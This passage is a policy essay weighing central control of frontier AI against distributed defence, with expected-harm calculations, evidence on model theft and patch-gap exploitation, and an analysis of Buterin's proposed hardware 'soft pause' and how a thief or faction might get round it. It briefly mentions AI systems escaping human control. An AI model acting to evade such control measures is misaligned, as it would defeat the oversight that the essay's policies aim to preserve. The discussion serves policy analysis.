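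Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors would only need to watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective.

This gradual loss is permanent, since people can't unlearn the cheaper method, but it's a poor example of brittleness. Defenders can see it coming, and the regime still protects newer models as it loses the old ones. Kapoor and Narayanan describe nonproliferation both as facing "constant erosion" and as a dam that will eventually break. Erosion better describes the past two years, but the dam would fit if a technical breakthrough suddenly made training cheap, as they fear.

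Toner's argument covers misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control. She is less hopeful that society could adapt to such systems, because it has no experience of machines more capable than people. She also thinks chip export controls are a more realistic way to limit who can build the very largest clusters than to keep a few chips from a terrorist.

### Whether a few months are enough

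Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that if control can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, governments should urgently use that time to build resilience. Toner calls these months an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread further or by forecasting the capability earlier. Toner supports limited restrictions to delay the spread, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early government testing could also help delay it. Their disagreement with supporters of temporary control is therefore smaller than the word "nonproliferation" suggests.

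Months may be enough for a well-staffed software company. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied the large American technology firms that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers who sell their findings then reported about half as many flaws in these firms' code and more in other companies', so other companies received some of the benefit.

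Mosk also found that the share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds. The share fell only because more flaws were disclosed, as the number exploited did not change. This is still good news, because the additional disclosures could have given attackers new targets and there is no evidence that they did.

Outside these firms, repairs have been much slower. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic, of which only 217 were marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Some findings were duplicates or mistakes, and the maintainers of the program curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports. But maintainers have to read a bad report before rejecting it. Seven months is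 also the top of Lee and Barry's range for the hacking lag, so a whole buffer has passed with few recorded repairs.

A security fix can help attackers before users install it. Firefox's developers publish the code of their fixes before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, when given such fixes, identified the flaws and produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious website. Users can also be slow to install an update, and many of WannaCry's victims had ignored a patch for two months.

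Biological defences vary even more in how long they take to develop. Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, which a government could start within months, and a universal flu vaccine, which researchers have sought for decades. Any months gained through control would be more useful if this work had begun before the dangerous model existed.

Governments may also waste the time they have to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many agencies and firms to work together, and that the US government is bad at organising this. They say restricting a few AI companies is easier because the executive can do it alone. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens their case for resilience as the main defence, because it gives reason to expect that preparation will be late or incomplete.

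### Replacing central control or adding to it

A critic of central control may want distributed defence to replace it or to supplement it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues for supplementing it, and calls adaptation "a crucial complement" to measures that restrict what AI can do. The case for replacement needs more evidence, and a simple example shows how much more.

Suppose the spread of a dangerous capability does 100 units of harm if defenders are unprepared and 30 if they are prepared. Suppose also that a control regime prevents all of this harm unless it suffers a lasting loss. In the earlier model of a race between containment and spread, the chance of a lasting loss within ten years was 18 percent with prompt containment and 86 percent with none. At 18 percent, the expected harm is

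central control alone: 0.18 × 100 = 18

distributed defence alone: 1 × 30 = 30

both: 0.18 × 30 = 5.4

Distributed defence alone leads to 30 units of harm because everyone has the capability from the start. The table also includes some less favourable assumptions, such as a 10 percent chance that a faction permanently captures the regime and does 100 units of harm.

| Assumptions | Central control alone | Distributed defence alone | Both |
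|---|---|---|---|
| 18% chance of lasting loss | 18 | 30 | 5.4 |
| 86% chance of lasting loss | 86 | 30 | 25.8 |
| 18% chance of lasting loss, 10% chance of permanent capture | 28 | 30 | 15.4 |
| 86% chance of lasting loss, 10% chance of permanent capture | 96 | 30 | 35.8 |
| 18% chance of lasting loss, preparation reduces harm only to 90 | 18 | 90 | 16.2 |

Without capture, central control alone does better than distributed defence alone as long as the chance of a lasting loss is below 30 percent. A critic who ignores containment would put that chance at 86 percent instead of 18, and so wrongly rank distributed defence above central control. Having both is the best policy at either figure. If control sometimes works and does no harm of its own, its tendency to fail is not a reason to abolish it.

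Capture can change that. When the chance of a lasting loss is 86 percent, a 10 percent chance of capture makes distributed defence alone the best choice, at 30 against 35.8, because the regime brings a serious danger in exchange for little protection. If p is the chance of a lasting loss and q the chance of permanent capture, adding central control to distributed defence reduces the expected harm only if

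q < 0.3 × (1 − p)

At p = 18 percent, the regime is worth having as long as the chance of capture is below about 25 percent. At p = 86 percent, that limit falls to about 4 percent. The case for replacing the regime therefore holds only if it usually fails to keep its secrets and there is a real chance that somebody captures it permanently.

Complacency can also change the ranking. Suppose a control regime makes defenders relax, so that the harm after a lasting loss is 65, halfway between the prepared and unprepared levels. Without capture, the expected harm with both policies in place is 11.7 at an 18 percent chance of loss, still much lower than the 30 expected without the regime. At an 86 percent chance it is 55.9, and society would do better without the regime. Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about neglected defences is therefore decisive only if lasting losses are likely.

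Preparation matters most for threats that defenders can do something about. If preparation reduces the harm only from 100 to 90, as it might for an engineered virus with no vaccine, distributed defence alone is by far the worst choice. If it reduces the harm to 5, distributed defence alone is better than central control alone, and adding central control prevents less than five more units of harm, which might be less than the harm its restrictions cause.

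The example leaves out the cost of both policies and the useful work people could have done with a restricted model. It also assumes that nobody can capture power without a control regime. Buterin warns that where attack is easier than defence, someone may pose as a protector and rule permanently, and a private company could also get far enough ahead to take over. Only the additional chance of capture that a regime creates should count against it. After a secret theft, even well-prepared defenders may do worse because they face a model they can't use themselves.

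The most serious omission is time. The example treats control as something that could keep a capability scarce for ten years, but if open models catch up within months, every fixed capability eventually spreads. Suppose instead that the capability does harm at a rate of 100 a year until defenders are prepared and 30 a year afterwards. If preparation takes a year and the capability is public from the start, being unprepared adds 70 units of harm. If control delays the spread by six months and defenders use them, it adds

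70 × (1 − 0.5) = 35

If they waste the six months, it still adds the full 70, but later. On these assumptions, Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the delay is valuable mainly for the preparation it allows, but it is still worth having.

### Theft, capture and safeguards

The evidence on theft weakens the case for replacing central control with distributed defence, because owners can often end stolen access and the regime can still guard other models after one model's weights are stolen. It doesn't weaken the case for adding distributed defence to central control, since patched software and screened DNA orders become more useful the more permanent a theft is.

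The evidence on capture is more mixed. Courts, legislatures and voters have reversed many captures and abuses, which weakens the argument for abolishing an ordinary licensing agency. That record is much less reassuring about a single project with the only advanced AI, since its leaders might use the AI to replace everyone who could refuse an order. The case for replacing such a project remains strong, and several competing projects under common security rules would be safer in this respect.

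The history of capture does not weaken the case for adding distributed defence, but many of the usual measures would help only a little against capture. Secure software makes it harder for a captured regime to break into its opponents' computers, but air filters and DNA screening do not stop it from arresting them. Protection against capture depends more on other groups having comparable AI models and on institutions that the regime does not control. Distributed defence also needs government money and coordination, so a faction that captured the government could weaken those defences.

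Layered safeguards weaken the case for replacement because they make lasting losses rarer and smaller. In the example, they would also reduce the value of adding distributed defence. Preparation saves 70 units when a lasting loss occurs, so it is worth 12.6 units at an 18 percent chance of loss but only 3.5 at 5 percent. If capabilities could spread only through theft, this would be a good reason to spend less on hospitals. However, securing one company's servers does not stop another company from building an equivalent model, and on current estimates somebody will publish one within months.

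Detecting a breach helps only if someone acts on the warning, and OpenAI's staff failed to do so in June. Outsiders who receive a warning may lack the time or money to act. Suppose a company detects 90 percent of thefts, but only 10 percent of the organisations at risk can respond to its warning. Then the warning protects an organisation in 9 percent of cases. Perfect detection would raise this to 10 percent, whereas enabling half the organisations to respond would raise it to 45 percent. Anthropic's backlog of unfixed findings suggests that the ability to respond is now often scarcer than the ability to detect.

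### Buterin's soft pause

Buterin strongly distrusts central control, but he has proposed an emergency brake on AI hardware as well as distributed defence. His preferred policy is legal liability, and he would consider extending it to the owners of hacked equipment that an AI uses to do catastrophic harm. That would give hospitals and power companies a reason to improve their security. The brake, which he calls a "soft pause", would shut down most of the world's AI computing power for a year or two if any of three international bodies withheld its weekly signature.

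At least one of the bodies would have no military ties, and ordinary laptops would be exempt. Buterin expects the nuisance of connecting once a week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops. He argues that having the ability to pause would do little harm to developers, and that a year of "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. The pause would be temporary, because he expects anything a supercomputer can do to be possible on a laptop about five years later. The extra time would go into stronger defences against hacking, pandemics and manipulation.

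The soft pause could stop a stolen model, which cancelling a login cannot do. If a thief ran the weights on chips with the lock, the model would stop within a week of the bodies withholding their signatures, even though the thief still had the file. But the lock would have to be built into new chips, and a thief who needs only 13 H100s could use old ones. The scheme would therefore work better against a huge training run or a large attack than against someone who wants the answer to one dangerous question.

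Requiring three signatures also changes the danger of capture. If each body had a 5 percent chance of being captured over ten years, independently of the others, the chance that all three were captured would be about 0.01 percent, so one faction could hardly keep the chips running against everyone else's wishes. But the chance that at least one was captured would be

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

or 14 percent, and one is enough to stop every chip or threaten to. Buterin has made it much harder to abuse the system for exclusive access and easier to abuse it for blackmail. If a faction refused to sign, governments could recover only by persuading or removing it, or by finding a way round the lock.

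A pause would also stop many of the AI systems that defenders use to find and repair software flaws. Defenders would have to work with consumer machines, older chips and human labour during the year or two the pause gained them. Exempting defenders would solve this problem, but somebody would then have to decide who counts as one, and Buterin designed the all-or-nothing signatures so that nobody could make that choice.
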